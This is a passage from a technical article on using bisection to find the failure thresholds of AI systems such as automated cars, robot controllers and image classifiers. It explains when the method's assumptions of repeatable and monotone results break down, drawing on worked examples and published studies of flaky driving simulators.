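# Finding the failure threshold of an AI system by bisection, and when the method's assumptions fail

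## How bisection finds a failure threshold, and what it assumes

Bisection finds the point at which a test result changes. The tester tries the middle of the range that must contain the change, discards the half that cannot contain it, and repeats the step on the other half. Testers of AI systems use bisection to find failure thresholds, such as the speed at which an automated car no longer stops in time or the amount of image noise at which a classifier begins to mislabel pictures. Each run takes simulator time or money, so the tester works within an *evaluation budget*, a limit on the number of runs. Bisection needs very few runs, provided that the system under test behaves in two particular ways.

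The *stress level* is the quantity the tester increases, such as a speed, the size of a disturbance or the severity of a prompt. The *response curve* gives the system's probability of failing at each stress level. The *failure threshold* is the stress level at which the system changes from passing to failing. Where results vary from run to run, it is the level at which the failure probability crosses a value the tester has stated in advance, such as 50 per cent.

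A system is *deterministic* if the same test gives the same result every time, so its response curve takes only the values 0 and 1. A response curve is *monotone* if a higher stress level never makes failure less likely. If a system has both properties and fails at all, its response curve is a single step, and the system passes every test below some stress level and fails every test above it. Bisection finds that level, which is enough to describe the whole curve.

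### The procedure and its cost

The search takes place inside a *bracket*, a pair of stress levels of which one passes and one fails. It runs as follows.

1. Choose the lowest and highest stress levels of interest, and a tolerance, meaning the width to which the bracket has to shrink.
2. Test both ends. If the lower end passes and the upper end fails, they form the first bracket. If both ends give the same result there is no bracket, and the search cannot start.
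3. Test the midpoint of the bracket.
4. If the midpoint passes, make it the new lower end. If it fails, make it the new upper end.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the bracket is no wider than the tolerance. Report both ends: the highest level that passed and the lowest that failed.

Every midpoint run halves the bracket, so a starting range of width R shrinks to R/2ⁿ after n runs. The tester wants R/2ⁿ to be no larger than the tolerance t, which means n ≥ log₂(R/t). By rounding that up to a whole number and adding two runs for the ends of the range, the tester can work out the total number of runs before starting. Textbooks sometimes apply the same logarithm to the error of the last midpoint, which is at most half the width of its bracket, as Kiel University's lecture notes *3.3 Interval Bisection Method* do. That saves one run but leaves the last midpoint untested. A tester who wants a level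 that the system has passed, and that lies within the tolerance of the threshold, needs the extra run.

No method that uses only pass/fail results is guaranteed to find the threshold in fewer runs than bisection. Each run has two possible outcomes, so n runs have at most 2ⁿ possible sequences of outcomes, and each sequence can identify only one final interval. At least nine runs are therefore needed to guarantee identifying the right interval out of 400, since eight runs allow only 256 sequences and nine allow 512.

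Bisection needs fewer runs when it cuts the bracket at the midpoint than when it cuts at a random point, the variant analyzed in *Convergence Analysis of the Random Bisection Method* (Bouthat, Luneau and Petitclerc, 2026). Suppose the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere in the bracket. A cut at fraction c leaves a fraction c of the bracket with probability c, and a fraction 1 − c with probability 1 − c, so the expected remaining fraction is c² + (1 − c)², which equals 1 − 2c(1 − c). This is smallest at the midpoint, where it equals 1/2. A cut drawn uniformly at random gives 2/3 on average, and at that rate the expected bracket takes 15 runs to shrink by a factor of 400, compared with nine for the midpoint.

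A tester with several simulators can also finish sooner by doing more runs in total. Three simultaneous tests at the quarter points cut the bracket to a quarter of its width, so five rounds (15 runs) narrow it at least as much as nine sequential runs. Numerical analysts call this multisection.

### A braking car, worked in full

A car braking for an obstacle is a convenient example because a formula gives the true failure threshold. The car takes 1 second to react and then brakes at 6 m/s². At a speed of v m/s, it travels v metres while reacting and v²/(2 × 6), or v²/12, metres while braking. It must stop within 50 metres, so it passes when v + v²/12 ≤ 50.

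The search starts with a range of 0 to 40 m/s and a tolerance of 0.1 m/s. The range is 400 times the tolerance, and log₂ 400 is about 8.64, so the search needs nine midpoint runs. As bisection requires, the car passes at one end of the range and fails at the other. At 0 m/s it needs no distance to stop, and at 40 m/s it needs 173 metres, which is more than it has.

| Run | Speed tested (m/s) | Stopping distance (m) | Result | Bracket afterwards (m/s) |
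|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 53.33 | fail | 0 to 20 |
| 2 | 10 | 18.33 | pass | 10 to 20 |
| 3 | 15 | 33.75 | pass | 15 to 20 |
| 4 | 17.5 | 43.02 | pass | 17.5 to 20 |
| 5 | 18.75 | 48.05 | pass | 18.75 to 20 |
| 6 | 19.375 | 50.66 | fail | 18.75 to 19.375 |
| 7 | 19.0625 | 49.34 | pass | 19.0625 to 19.375 |
| 8 | 19.2188 | 49.999 | pass | 19.2188 to 19.375 |
| 9 | 19.2969 | 50.33 | fail | 19.2188 to 19.2969 |

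Solving the quadratic gives a threshold of √636 − 6, or 19.22 m/s. The final bracket contains it and is 0.078 m/s wide. (Run 8 passed with about a millimetre to spare.)

A grid of tests spaced 0.1 m/s apart from 0 to 40 m/s would take about 400 runs. A tester who started at zero, went up in the same steps and stopped at the first failure would still need 194. Tightening the tolerance to 0.01 m/s adds only three runs to bisection, but increases the grid's total to about 4,000.

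Bisection ignores some of the information the runs provide. Run 1 overshot by only 3.33 metres, which suggests that the threshold is not far below 20 m/s, but the next test is still at 10 m/s. Faster methods use such information. Newton's method, for example, uses the slope of the curve, but Bouthat and colleagues point out that in many problems the slope is unknown or at best approximate. A test that reports only "collision" or "no collision" provides no slope.

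Both assumptions hold here because the formula always returns the same distance for a given v, and v + v²/12 rises with v. An AI system has no such formula, and even a driving simulator may produce different results when the same test is repeated.

### When the response curve is not monotone

After a pass at the midpoint, the tester discards the lower half of the bracket without testing it. Only monotonicity justifies that step, meaning that if the system passes at 10 m/s, it must also pass at every lower speed. Without this assumption, a pass at 10 m/s doesn't show that the system would pass at any other speed.

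As long as the answers are repeatable, the search still closes in on a genuine change from pass to fail, though it may not be the lowest one. The lower end of the bracket always passes and the upper end always fails, because the rule for replacing them preserves both facts. There must therefore be at least one change between them, however narrow the bracket becomes. The same thing happens when mathematicians use bisection to find where a function equals zero. Kiel University's notes warn that if there are several such points, the method finds one of them, does not detect the others, and offers no way to tell in advance which one it will find.

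Bisection can miss a *failure band*, a range of failing levels with passing levels on both sides. For example, a system with stress levels from 0 to 1 might fail from 0.30 to 0.35 and again from 0.70 to 1. Bisection tests the ends, 0 (pass) and 1 (fail), then 0.50 (pass), 0.75 (fail), 0.625 (pass), 0.6875 (pass) and 0.71875 (fail), and eventually converges on 0.70. After the pass at 0.50, it never tests below that level again, so more tests would only make the estimate of 0.70 more precise. An engineer who read the result as "safe up to 0.70" would miss the failures from 0.30 to 0.35.

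Whether the search finds the band depends largely on luck. If the same search on the same system starts with an upper end of 0.70, the first midpoint is 0.35, which fails, so the search continues below 0.35 and returns 0.30. If the search keeps its original range of 0 to 1, and a band of width 0.05 is equally likely to lie anywhere below 0.70, bisection misses the band in about 83 per cent of placements, because its only midpoints in that region are 0.50, 0.625, 0.6875 and a handful just under 0.70.

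If the system's answers are repeatable, a bisection run also cannot produce evidence against monotonicity. Each midpoint lies above every level that has passed so far and below every level that has failed, so the finished record always shows passes at the bottom and failures at the top, as it would for a monotone system. Evidence against monotonicity has to come from tests outside the bracket or from an argument about the system.

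Monotonicity can sometimes be proved. In *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations*, Kraske, Ho and colleagues (2026) study decision policies for machines, such as planetary rovers, that perceive their surroundings only through unreliable sensors. (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical model of that situation.) Their stress level, δ, is the most that any probability in the sensor model may differ from its assumed value. The policy passes at δ if its expected reward stays within a stated loss under the worst sensor model that δ allows. Before they bisect, they prove that this test is monotone. Every sensor model allowed at one δ is also allowed at any larger δ, so if the policy fails under one of those models, it fails at every larger δ too.

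The proof works because the test covers every error *up to* size δ, which makes it monotone by construction. A test with one particular error of *exactly* size δ is not guaranteed to be monotone. However, covering every error means that each "run" of the search requires optimising over all the sensor models in the set. If the error can change with the history of the mission, the computing time grows polynomially with the size of the problem, but if the error has to stay the same throughout, the bound on the time is exponential. A tester who can only run a system and observe the results cannot compute a worst case.

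Kraske and colleagues also separate two guarantees that tend to be confused in reports of a threshold. The first is that the returned value itself passes, which doesn't require monotonicity, only that the lower end passes at the start. The second is that the returned value lies within the tolerance of the largest passing value, for which they do assume monotonicity. They rely on the same assumption when checking the ends of the range. If the policy passes at both δ = 0 and δ = 1, the algorithm declares the whole range tolerable and stops. This is correct for their worst-case test, but if a system passed at both ends and failed in the middle, the algorithm would declare failing values tolerable.

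The weaker guarantee is enough for some uses. *Boundary State Generation for Testing and Improvement of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2023) describes a search that starts from a pair of neighbouring driving situations that a driving model handles successfully. It alters the pair step by step, then runs a binary search along the list of altered pairs to find one where the model fails in one situation and succeeds in the other. Any such pair is useful, even if it is not the first on the list.

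### What it costs to find a failure band

A tester who suspects a band has to look for it another way, which takes many more tests. In *Stabilizing Dynamical Systems via Policy Gradient Methods*, Perdomo, Umenberger and Simchowitz (2021) give bounds for both cases. Their goal is to find any value in a target interval that fills a fraction Δ of the range. If the function they are searching never decreases, binary search (another name for bisection) needs at most log₂(1/Δ) steps, rounded up. Without that property, they test at random, and (1/Δ) ln(1/δ) tests suffice, where δ now stands for the chance they will accept that the search will fail.

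One random test misses the interval with probability 1 − Δ, so n tests all miss it with probability (1 − Δ)ⁿ. This is less than e^(−Δn), which falls to δ when n reaches (1/Δ) ln(1/δ). With Δ = 0.01 and a 5 per cent chance of missing the interval (δ = 0.05), random testing takes about 300 tests, compared with seven for bisection.

A regular grid does better than random testing. If neighbouring tests are no further apart than the band's width, Δ, at least one must land in the band, so about 1/Δ tests are enough to find it.

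| Share of the range that the target fills | Bisection, if monotone | Grid | Random testing, 5% chance of missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5 | 20 | 60 |
| 0.01 | 7 | 100 | 300 |
| 0.001 | 10 | 1,000 | 3,000 |

A cleverer search cannot get around this, because as long as every test passes, the results give no information about where a band might be, and n tests always leave a gap at least 1/(n + 1) of the range wide that could contain one. The grid's main weakness is that the tester must decide how narrow a band is worth catching before seeing one. For example, tests at 0, 0.2, 0.4 and so on miss the band from 0.30 to 0.35.

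Perdomo and colleagues look for a controller that keeps an unstable system, such as a pole balanced on a cart, from running away. At each stage they search for a discount factor that raises the controller's cost by a moderate amount. For linear systems, the cost never falls as the discount factor rises, so they can use bisection, and their bound on the number of queries grows with the logarithm of a constant that measures how hard the system is to control. For nonlinear systems, they write, this monotonicity "breaks down", so they use random search, and the bound grows with the fourth power of the same constant. Doubling the constant adds a few queries to the first bound and multiplies the second by 16. Both bounds are upper limits, and they chose random search partly to simplify the analysis, so a better method may exist for their systems.

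*Identification of Failure Regions for Programs with Numeric Inputs* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2020) cites several independent studies of ordinary software which found that failing inputs tend to cluster in contiguous regions, and one which found that blocks and strips are more common than scattered points. If AI systems resemble ordinary programs in this respect, a moderately fine grid will find many of their failure regions. Bisection still misses the contiguous band from 0.30 to 0.35, because the method assumes that failure is monotone.

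Huang and colleagues report an analysis by Chen and Merkel, which found that a tester who knows a failure region's size, shape and orientation, but not its location, still needs at least half as many tests as random testing needs on average to find it. The band of width 0.05 is consistent with that limit. Random testing hits the band after 20 tests on average, and working through a grid of 20 points in random order hits it after about ten.

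Once a tester has found a single failing level, bisection becomes useful again. Suppose a grid test at 0.32 fails. Bisection between 0 and 0.32 finds the lower edge of the failing band at 0.30, and bisection between 0.32 and a passing level such as 0.50 finds the upper edge at 0.35, each in a handful of runs. Huang and colleagues propose a similar method for several input parameters. It starts from one failing input, steps outward in a fixed direction, and halves the step and turns back whenever it leaves the failing region. For this to work, they assume that there is only one failure region and that it is convex, with no dents or holes. Any straight line outward from a failing point then crosses the edge exactly once, so monotonicity holds along that line.

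### Noise is a separate problem

So far we have assumed that repeated runs at the same stress give the same result. But even when the response curve is monotone, with a chance of failure that rises steadily with stress, any single run near the threshold could pass or fail. One misleading result early on then sends the search into the wrong half, and further halving cannot bring it back. The obvious remedy is to run the test many times at each midpoint. *Adaptive Gaussian Process Search for Simulation-Based Sample Size Estimation* (Olaniran, Shamsutdinova and colleagues, 2026) uses bisection to find the smallest dataset on which a medical prediction model reaches a target accuracy, and aggregates many simulated results at each midpoint before choosing a half. Even so, a rival method that fits a smooth curve to all the results so far gave the steadiest estimates in nine of the paper's twelve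 comparisons. Repetition also does not help with a failure band, since in the example with failures from 0.30 to 0.35, a thousand runs at 0.50 would all pass.

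## Driving simulators: are they repeatable and monotone?

Bisection assumes that the same test gives the same result every time and that a harder condition, such as a higher speed or thicker fog, never makes a test easier to pass. Driving simulators can violate both assumptions. In some widely used simulators, many tests are *flaky*, meaning that they pass on some runs and fail on others when the tester has changed nothing, even though a program computes every movement in the virtual world. And even a perfectly repeatable simulator can contain a scenario in which a car crashes at moderate speeds but not at low or high ones.

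### How often the result changes

CARLA is an open-source driving simulator built on the Unreal game engine. In *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin (2025) split the scenarios of a standard CARLA benchmark into 128 pieces of about five minutes and ran each piece ten times. The driver was TransFuser++, a neural network that turns camera and laser-scanner readings into steering, throttle and brake commands. They kept its weights fixed and controlled its randomness, so they attributed any variation to the simulator.

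After each run, the researchers counted violations of eight safety requirements, such as collisions with vehicles and running a red light. They called a scenario potentially flaky if the counts differed between any of the ten runs, as they did for 40 of the 128 scenarios (31.3 per cent). For a tester who only needs a pass or fail result, this figure may overstate or understate the flakiness. It includes any scenario with one collision on some runs and two on others, even though that scenario fails every time. It can also miss scenarios that rarely fail, because one that fails on 5 per cent of runs has about a 60 per cent chance of passing all ten.

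In the most variable scenario, the variation came from measurement. A software bug let the car drive through a street barrier on every run, but CARLA recorded anywhere from zero to five collisions. In another scenario, the driving itself varied between runs. The car met a red car at a four-way stop and got through safely, hit the red car, got stuck facing it, or got stuck and then forced its way out, hitting both the red car and a motorcyclist.

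Results were much steadier for some safety requirements than for others. In the 40 flaky scenarios, the number of collisions with other vehicles had an average standard deviation of 0.30 across the ten runs, compared with 0.03 for running a red light and zero for collisions with pedestrians. A search for the speed at which a car starts hitting other vehicles would therefore be much noisier than a search in the same simulator for the speed at which it starts running red lights.

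Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, compared five combinations of simulator, driving system and test generator. Three used the CARLA simulator, one each with its built-in controller, Pylot (separate modules for perception, planning and control) and Transfuser (a single network that does everything). The other two used the BeamNG simulator with its built-in driver. They generated 1,000 random tests for each combination, or 100 for Transfuser because it was slow, and ran every test ten times.

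They measured flakiness in two ways. Each run produces a numerical score, such as the smallest distance between the car and another vehicle, and a threshold turns that score into a pass or a fail. *Soft flakiness* is the difference between the highest and lowest scores over the ten runs. A test is *hard flaky* if its scores fall on both sides of the threshold. The table shows the percentage of hard flaky tests for each requirement.

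| Simulator and driver | Stay in lane | Keep clear of vehicles | Keep clear of static objects | Reach the destination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, built-in controller | 6.0 | 6.6 | 16.3 | 4.0 |
| CARLA, Pylot | 1.2 | 6.4 | 0 | 0 |
| CARLA, Transfuser | 40 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| BeamNG, built-in driver | 66.9 | 74.4 | 32.8 | 22.7 |
| BeamNG, single-lane road only | 0.9 | not tested | not tested | not tested |

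The last two rows use the same simulator and driver, but the flakiness rate for lane-keeping falls from 66.9 per cent to 0.9 per cent when the test contains only a single-lane road. The simpler tests leave out other traffic, weather and junctions, so the comparison can't show which of these matters most. But the flakiness rate clearly depends on the whole test setup, so a rate measured in one set of tests can't be applied to others in the same simulator.

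Soft flakiness is more common. Amini and colleagues count a variation as noticeable if it exceeds 5 per cent of the largest variation seen for that score in that arrangement, and by this standard between 4 and 98 per cent of tests varied noticeably. (Their introduction gives 4 to 68 per cent, which matches their data if Transfuser is left out.) The 98 per cent figure is for Transfuser's distance to its destination, and none of the verdicts based on that score changed. Bisection can tolerate a varying score as long as it stays on the same side of the pass/fail threshold. Variation is more likely to change the verdict when the score is close to that threshold, and bisection does most of its runs there.

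Repeating each test also revealed more failures. Amini and colleagues ran 20 batches of 50 random tests, once with a single run per test and once with ten, counting a test as a failure if any of its ten runs failed. In BeamNG, the number of tests that failed lane-keeping rose from 240 to 669, while the number that failed to keep clear of vehicles rose only from 712 to 744. With Pylot, the number that failed to keep clear of vehicles rose from 19 to 66. Some increase is inevitable, since ten runs give a test ten chances to fail.

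One of the study's comparisons is hard to believe. With CARLA's built-in controller, the car came too close to another vehicle on at least one of ten runs in 645 tests, but it never did when each test ran once. If each of those tests fails at least one time in ten, running each once should produce about 64 failures or more. Chance can't plausibly explain zero, so the two batches probably differed in something besides the number of repeats.

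The "any failure in ten" rule also changes which threshold the search estimates. If a single run fails with probability p, at least one of ten runs fails with probability 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰, which reaches one half when p is about 0.067. The search therefore estimates the stress level at which about 7 per cent of runs fail, which may be well below the level at which half of them fail. That may be a sensible choice for a safety test, but the tester has to state it when reporting the threshold.

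### Where the variation comes from

Rounding makes repeated simulator runs differ only if something else changes the order of the additions, though people often blame rounding itself. Computers store most decimal numbers approximately, so the result of a sum can depend on that order. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues (2021) point out in *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* that rounding errors are repeatable, so the same additions in the same order give the same result every time.

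Thread scheduling can make runs of the same simulation differ. The simulator divides its work among threads that run on several processor cores and a graphics card, and the operating system decides which thread goes next. If two threads have equal priority, that choice may differ between runs, so a car's position may be updated before a sensor reading on one run and after it on the next.

Rendering can affect the physics too. A game engine advances its world in small time steps, and many engines set the length of the next step to the time taken to draw the previous frame. This keeps a game smooth, but a busy graphics card then changes the physics calculation. A fixed time step removes this source of variation. Scheduling events by simulated time also helps, since a simulator that uses the computer's clock may behave differently on a slower machine.

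Messages between the simulator and the driving system are another source of variation. If an image arrives slightly late, the driving system acts on a different picture of the road. Amini and colleagues also noticed that CARLA and BeamNG add random noise to camera images, which is useful for training a network but makes tests harder to repeat.

To measure these effects, Chance and colleagues ran six T-junction scenarios 1,000 times each in CARLA with a fixed time step. They also artificially loaded the processor and graphics card. The vehicles and pedestrians followed fixed waypoints, so no learned driver was involved. The largest standard deviation of any road user's position at any moment was 3 cm for two vehicles that did not collide, 7 cm when a pedestrian also crossed the road, and 59 cm when a vehicle hit the pedestrian. Scenarios with only pedestrians repeated to within a billionth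 of a millimetre.

Every scenario stayed within the 1 cm tolerance when the researchers kept the load on the machine at or below about 75 per cent and ignored everything after a collision. Ignoring what follows a collision doesn't affect a search for the threshold at which the car collides, because the first impact decides the result of each test. The variation could also be rare. In earlier trials by the same group, 997 of 1,000 runs agreed almost perfectly and three were off by more than about 10 cm. At that rate, a tester who did 100 runs would have a 74 per cent chance of seeing no problem.

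An error of a few centimetres hardly matters when a single car brakes for a fixed obstacle. In the braking example, stopping distance near the threshold grows by about 4.2 metres for each extra 1 m/s, so a 7 cm error shifts the threshold by less than 0.02 m/s. Such errors matter much more when road users react to each other. Osikowicz and colleagues suspect that the four-way stop had four outcomes because tiny differences in vehicle positions changed what each driver did next.

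Most flaky failures look like real driving rather than simulator glitches. Amini and colleagues watched videos of 40 flaky tests from the two CARLA arrangements with the built-in controller and Pylot. Only one showed something physically impossible, when the streets disappeared from under the car. In 11 the vehicles became unstable, for example by suddenly spinning, and in 28 the runs differed in ordinary ways, such as whether the car hit another vehicle. A tester who discarded every flaky test would also discard these possible failures.

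### When the controller is random

So far the noise has come from the simulator, but results can vary even with a repeatable simulator if the system under test makes random choices. Valle, Ali and Arrieta (2026), in *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions*, studied three systems that distinguish these two sources of noise.

- An elevator dispatcher made by the company Orona decides which elevator answers each call. The building simulator is deterministic, but the dispatcher uses a genetic algorithm, which searches for good assignments partly at random.
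- A small rover follows a track using a neural network. Here most of the noise comes from outside the controller: the physics simulator, the timing of images, and delays in the messages between components.
- A robot arm runs GR00T N1.7, a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and a written instruction and produces movements. The model generates each movement from random noise, so the same image and instruction can lead to a successful grasp on one run and a miss on the next.

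The meaning of a failure threshold depends on whether the noise comes from the simulator or the robot arm. A better simulator would remove some of the variation caused by a noisy one, but variation from the arm is part of the product, and a customer's robot will have it too. The tester can make the arm repeatable by fixing the random seed, the number from which a program generates its random choices, but bisection will then find a threshold only for that seed.

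Bisecting under several seeds can recover the full response curve if the system is monotone under each seed. The system fails at a given stress level under every seed whose threshold is at or below that level, so the share of such seeds estimates the failure probability there. The median threshold estimates the 50 per cent point. Twenty seeds with nine midpoint runs each would take 180 runs, plus the tests at the ends of the range. Monotonicity under each seed is a strong condition, because a small change in the stress level gives the arm slightly different images, and the same random numbers may then produce a different sequence of movements.

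Valle and colleagues used *delta debugging* to shorten failing tests, rather than to find a threshold. Delta debugging removes parts of a failing test and checks whether it still fails. This is useful because a full day of elevator traffic, for example, may contain thousands of passengers, of whom only the last few matter. Their version closely resembles bisection. Suppose the rover leaves the track at the 17th of 20 recorded positions. The algorithm starts the rover at position 9 instead of position 1, and it still fails. It also fails when started at 13, but not at 15, so the algorithm tries 14 next. As in any bisection, one misleading result can send the search in the wrong direction.

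They therefore replaced the single verdict with a comparison between two sets of runs. The original test runs 30 times, and a clustering algorithm groups the failures by their characteristics, since the same test can fail in different ways. The largest group becomes the target. Each shortened test then also runs 30 times, and has to meet two conditions:

1. It must reproduce the target failure often enough. The odds of the failure in the original test, divided by the odds in the shortened test, may be at most 1.68.
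2. Its failures must resemble the original ones. A statistical test (the Mann-Whitney test) must find no significant difference in any of the measured characteristics.

For example, if the original test produces the target failure on 24 of 30 runs, its odds are 24 to 6, or 4. A shortened test with 22 failures has odds of 2.75, which gives a ratio of 1.45, so it meets the first condition. One with 21 failures has a ratio of 1.71 and is rejected. With only a few failures to compare, the second condition may miss a real difference.

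Valle and colleagues found that the shortened tests often reproduced the failure more reliably than the originals, including in all six elevator scenarios. After shortening by their faster method, the median reproduction rate was 100 per cent on two of the rover's three tracks and above 80 per cent on the third. They explain that shortening removes parts of the run in which random effects would build up before the failure. The first condition may also contribute, since it rejects tests that fail much less often than the original and accepts any that fail more often. Still, their explanation is plausible, and it suggests a simple precaution for a threshold search, which is to start each run as close as possible to the event being tested.

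At 30 runs per decision and five minutes per run, a search with nine midpoints would take 270 runs, or 22.5 hours, compared with 45 minutes for plain bisection. The faster method runs each shortened test once and continues provisionally if the failure looks right. It does the full 30 runs only when a test seems to pass or the search is about to finish, and returns to an earlier version if those runs don't confirm the result.

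Fewer repeats are sometimes enough. With ten per decision, the shortened tests reproduced the failure every time in four of the six elevator scenarios. But on one rover track, a search with ten repeats per decision took about two hours and produced tests that reproduced the failure only 56 per cent of the time. With 30 repeats, the search took 3.3 hours and the rate rose to 100 per cent. With 40, it took 12 hours and the rate was 95.5 per cent. Each figure is an average of only five searches, so small differences between them are unreliable.

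Amini and colleagues tried to reduce repeat runs by training classifiers to predict, from a single run, whether a test's scores would vary noticeably. The best classifiers reached F1 scores (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) of 82 to 96 per cent. But the training data for each arrangement came from 1,000 tests run ten times each, which is reasonable for a large testing programme but too much for finding one threshold. Bayesian searches, which combine the evidence from every run, are more suitable when only a few runs are possible.

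### Repeatability can be engineered

Simulation is not always noisy. Osikowicz and colleagues also tested MetaDrive, a lightweight simulator designed for training driving agents. They ran 200 randomly generated scenarios ten times each and found no flaky tests. Every vehicle's recorded path was also identical across the repeats of each scenario. Running scenarios one after another caused problems at first because the environment did not reset properly, but re-initialising it before each run solved them.

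MetaDrive's scenarios had no pedestrians or cyclists, and the driver was a small network that read simulated distance sensors instead of camera images. The experiment therefore can't show that a simulator as detailed as CARLA could be equally repeatable at the same speed. It does show that a simulated road with traffic can give repeatable results.

DeFT (2026) takes a narrower approach and replays a planning module deterministically. A replay that relies on recorded inputs can show whether a module gives the same output twice, but a search for a failure speed needs new inputs at each speed tested.

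A "deterministic" setting may not make a simulator repeatable. Chance and colleagues tried several such options in Unreal Engine, and none significantly reduced the variation between runs. Osikowicz and colleagues advise testers to measure this variation before the main experiment by running at least 30 scenarios ten times each, which takes about 25 hours at five minutes per run. For a single threshold, it would take less time to repeat a few tests near the expected answer, where a changed verdict harms the estimate most.

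*Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) describes a framework called digital siblings, which tests a driving system in two simulators and assumes that a result is more reliable when both produce it. Agreement is useful evidence far from the failure threshold, but close to it even two perfectly repeatable simulators can disagree. If the threshold is 19 m/s in one and 20 m/s in the other, every speed in between passes in one and fails in the other.

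A sensitive scenario can also be non-monotone even when the simulator is repeatable. If a deterministic simulator ran the encounter at the four-way stop, it would produce the same outcome every time at a given speed. But at a speed 0.01 m/s higher, the cars might arrive in slightly different positions and the outcome could change, then change back at the next speed. The response curve could therefore have many narrow failure bands even without noise.

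### A car that crashes only at moderate speeds

Even a simple scenario can produce a failure band. Suppose a car travels at constant speed towards a crossing 60 metres ahead, and another vehicle blocks the crossing from second 3 to second 4. For now, we treat both vehicles as points. At speed v, the car arrives after 60/v seconds, so it collides if 60/v is between 3 and 4, that is, at speeds from 15 to 20 m/s.

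| Speed (m/s) | Arrival time (s) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.00 | pass |
| 12 | 5.00 | pass |
| 15 | 4.00 | fail |
| 17.5 | 3.43 | fail |
| 20 | 3.00 | fail |
| 24 | 2.50 | pass |
| 30 | 2.00 | pass |

Everything in this example is deterministic, and the car crashes in a band covering a quarter of the speed range. A tester who starts with 10 and 30 m/s gets two passes, so there is no bracket to bisect. Once another test finds a failing speed, such as 17.5 m/s, bisection can locate both edges of the band.

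More realistic assumptions do not remove the band. If the car is 4.5 metres long and the blocked strip is 2 metres wide, the car has to travel 66.5 metres to get clear, and the band's upper edge moves from 20 to about 22.2 m/s. Emergency brakes with a 1-second reaction time do not remove the band either, because any car that would collide reaches the crossing within a second after the vehicle appears, before it can brake.

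The tester can make the band of failing speeds easier to find by spacing the tests equally in arrival time instead of speed. If a vehicle blocks a crossing at distance d from time a to time b, the failing speeds run from d/b to d/a, a width of d(b − a)/(ab). At a distance of 60 m, a one-second blockage produces a band 5 m/s wide if it begins at second 3, but only 0.67 m/s wide if it begins at second 9, so equal steps in speed can miss a late blockage. Equal steps in arrival time will catch it if they are no longer than the blockage. For example, speeds of 30, 20, 15, 12 and 10 m/s arrive after 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 seconds, so these five tests catch any blockage of at least one second within that period.

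Alternatively, the tester can use the time at which the vehicle leaves the crossing as the stress level. The car stays at 12 m/s, so it arrives after 5 seconds, and the vehicle still enters the crossing at second 3. The car passes if the vehicle leaves before second 5 and fails if it leaves later, so bisection can find the single threshold.

This version stays monotone for any deterministic driver that can't foresee when the vehicle will leave, including one that brakes or swerves. Suppose the car hits the vehicle during a short blockage. In a run with a longer blockage, everything is identical up to the moment of that collision, so the collision happens again. The simulator and the crossing are the same as before, and only the quantity being increased has changed. Monotonicity belongs to the scenario and the chosen parameter, and a tester has to establish it for each new pair. (When several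 parameters vary together, the failing tests form a region, whose boundary needs other methods.)

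## The smallest perturbation that defeats a classifier or a control policy

In the crossing example, a different choice of stress level turned a failure band into a single threshold. Testers have a similar choice with perturbations, such as small changes to a picture or errors in a sensor. In a *worst-case test*, the tester asks whether any perturbation of size at most ε makes the system fail. In a *line test*, the tester picks one perturbation, such as a particular noise pattern, scales it to size ε and asks whether the system fails. The worst-case answer is monotone for every system, but the line answer may change back and forth as ε grows.

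A worst-case test takes far longer than a line test, which runs the system only once. It has to cover every perturbation within the limit, usually with a mathematical solver that may need an hour or more. Bisection keeps the number of worst-case tests small.

### Why the worst-case answer is monotone

A digital picture is a list of numbers, which testers usually scale to lie between 0 and 1. The ℓ1 size of a perturbation is the sum of the absolute changes to these numbers, and the ℓ∞ size is the largest absolute change. (Changes to a prompt have no such natural measure.) A picture is a *counterexample* at ε if it is within distance ε of the original and the classifier mislabels it.

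Suppose a classifier labels a picture correctly, and let S(ε) be the set of all pictures within distance ε of that original. If ε₁ is smaller than ε₂, S(ε₂) contains every picture in S(ε₁), including any that the classifier mislabels. A classifier that fails at ε₁ therefore also fails at ε₂, and one that passes at ε₂ passes at every smaller ε. The response curve is a single step, and the failure threshold is the distance from the original to the nearest picture that the classifier mislabels.

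The argument holds for any classifier, including neural networks and decision trees, as long as the tester keeps the original picture and the measure of size the same and doesn't tighten any other limit on the perturbations as ε grows.

The answer is also repeatable, since a network with fixed weights either has a counterexample within ε or doesn't. Both of bisection's assumptions therefore hold. For ordinary digital pictures, bisection could find the threshold exactly. If every pixel value is a multiple of 1/255, so is the ℓ1 distance between any two pictures. Once the bracket runs from one multiple of 1/255 to the next, its upper end is the threshold. A greyscale picture with 784 pixels has at most 784 × 255 = 199,920 such steps, so 18 midpoint tests would be enough if every test gave an answer.

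### Bisecting with an exact verifier

An exact verifier is a program that, given enough time, either proves that no counterexample exists within ε or produces one. Kim and Luedtke (2025), in *On Integer Programming for the Binarized Neural Network Verification Problem*, built one for binarized networks. The weights in these networks are −1, 0 or 1, and each hidden neuron has only two possible outputs, which saves memory and power on small devices.

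To test the worst case, the verifier looks for the picture within ε that maximises the score of a wrong label minus the score of the right label. If the maximum is positive, that picture is a counterexample. If it is zero or negative, the verifier has proved that there is no counterexample within ε.

The solver doesn't have to find the exact maximum. It tracks the largest difference it has found so far and a proven upper bound on the difference for any allowed picture. It can stop as soon as the largest difference is positive or the upper bound is zero or negative.

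To find the largest ε that the solver can verify for a given picture, Kim and Luedtke double ε until verification fails and then bisect:

1. Test ε = 1, measured by ℓ1 size.
2. If the solver verifies the network at that ε, double it and test again.
3. When verification first fails, make that ε the upper end of the bracket and the last verified ε the lower end.
4. Bisect for the remaining rounds.

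Doubling avoids having to guess an upper end in advance. Kim and Luedtke allowed six rounds per picture, so the precision depends on where verification first fails. If it first fails at ε = 1, five rounds are left and the final bracket is 1/32 wide. If it first fails at 8, two rounds are left to narrow the bracket between 4 and 8, and the final bracket is 1 wide. If it first fails at 16, the final bracket is 4 wide.

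### When the verifier runs out of time

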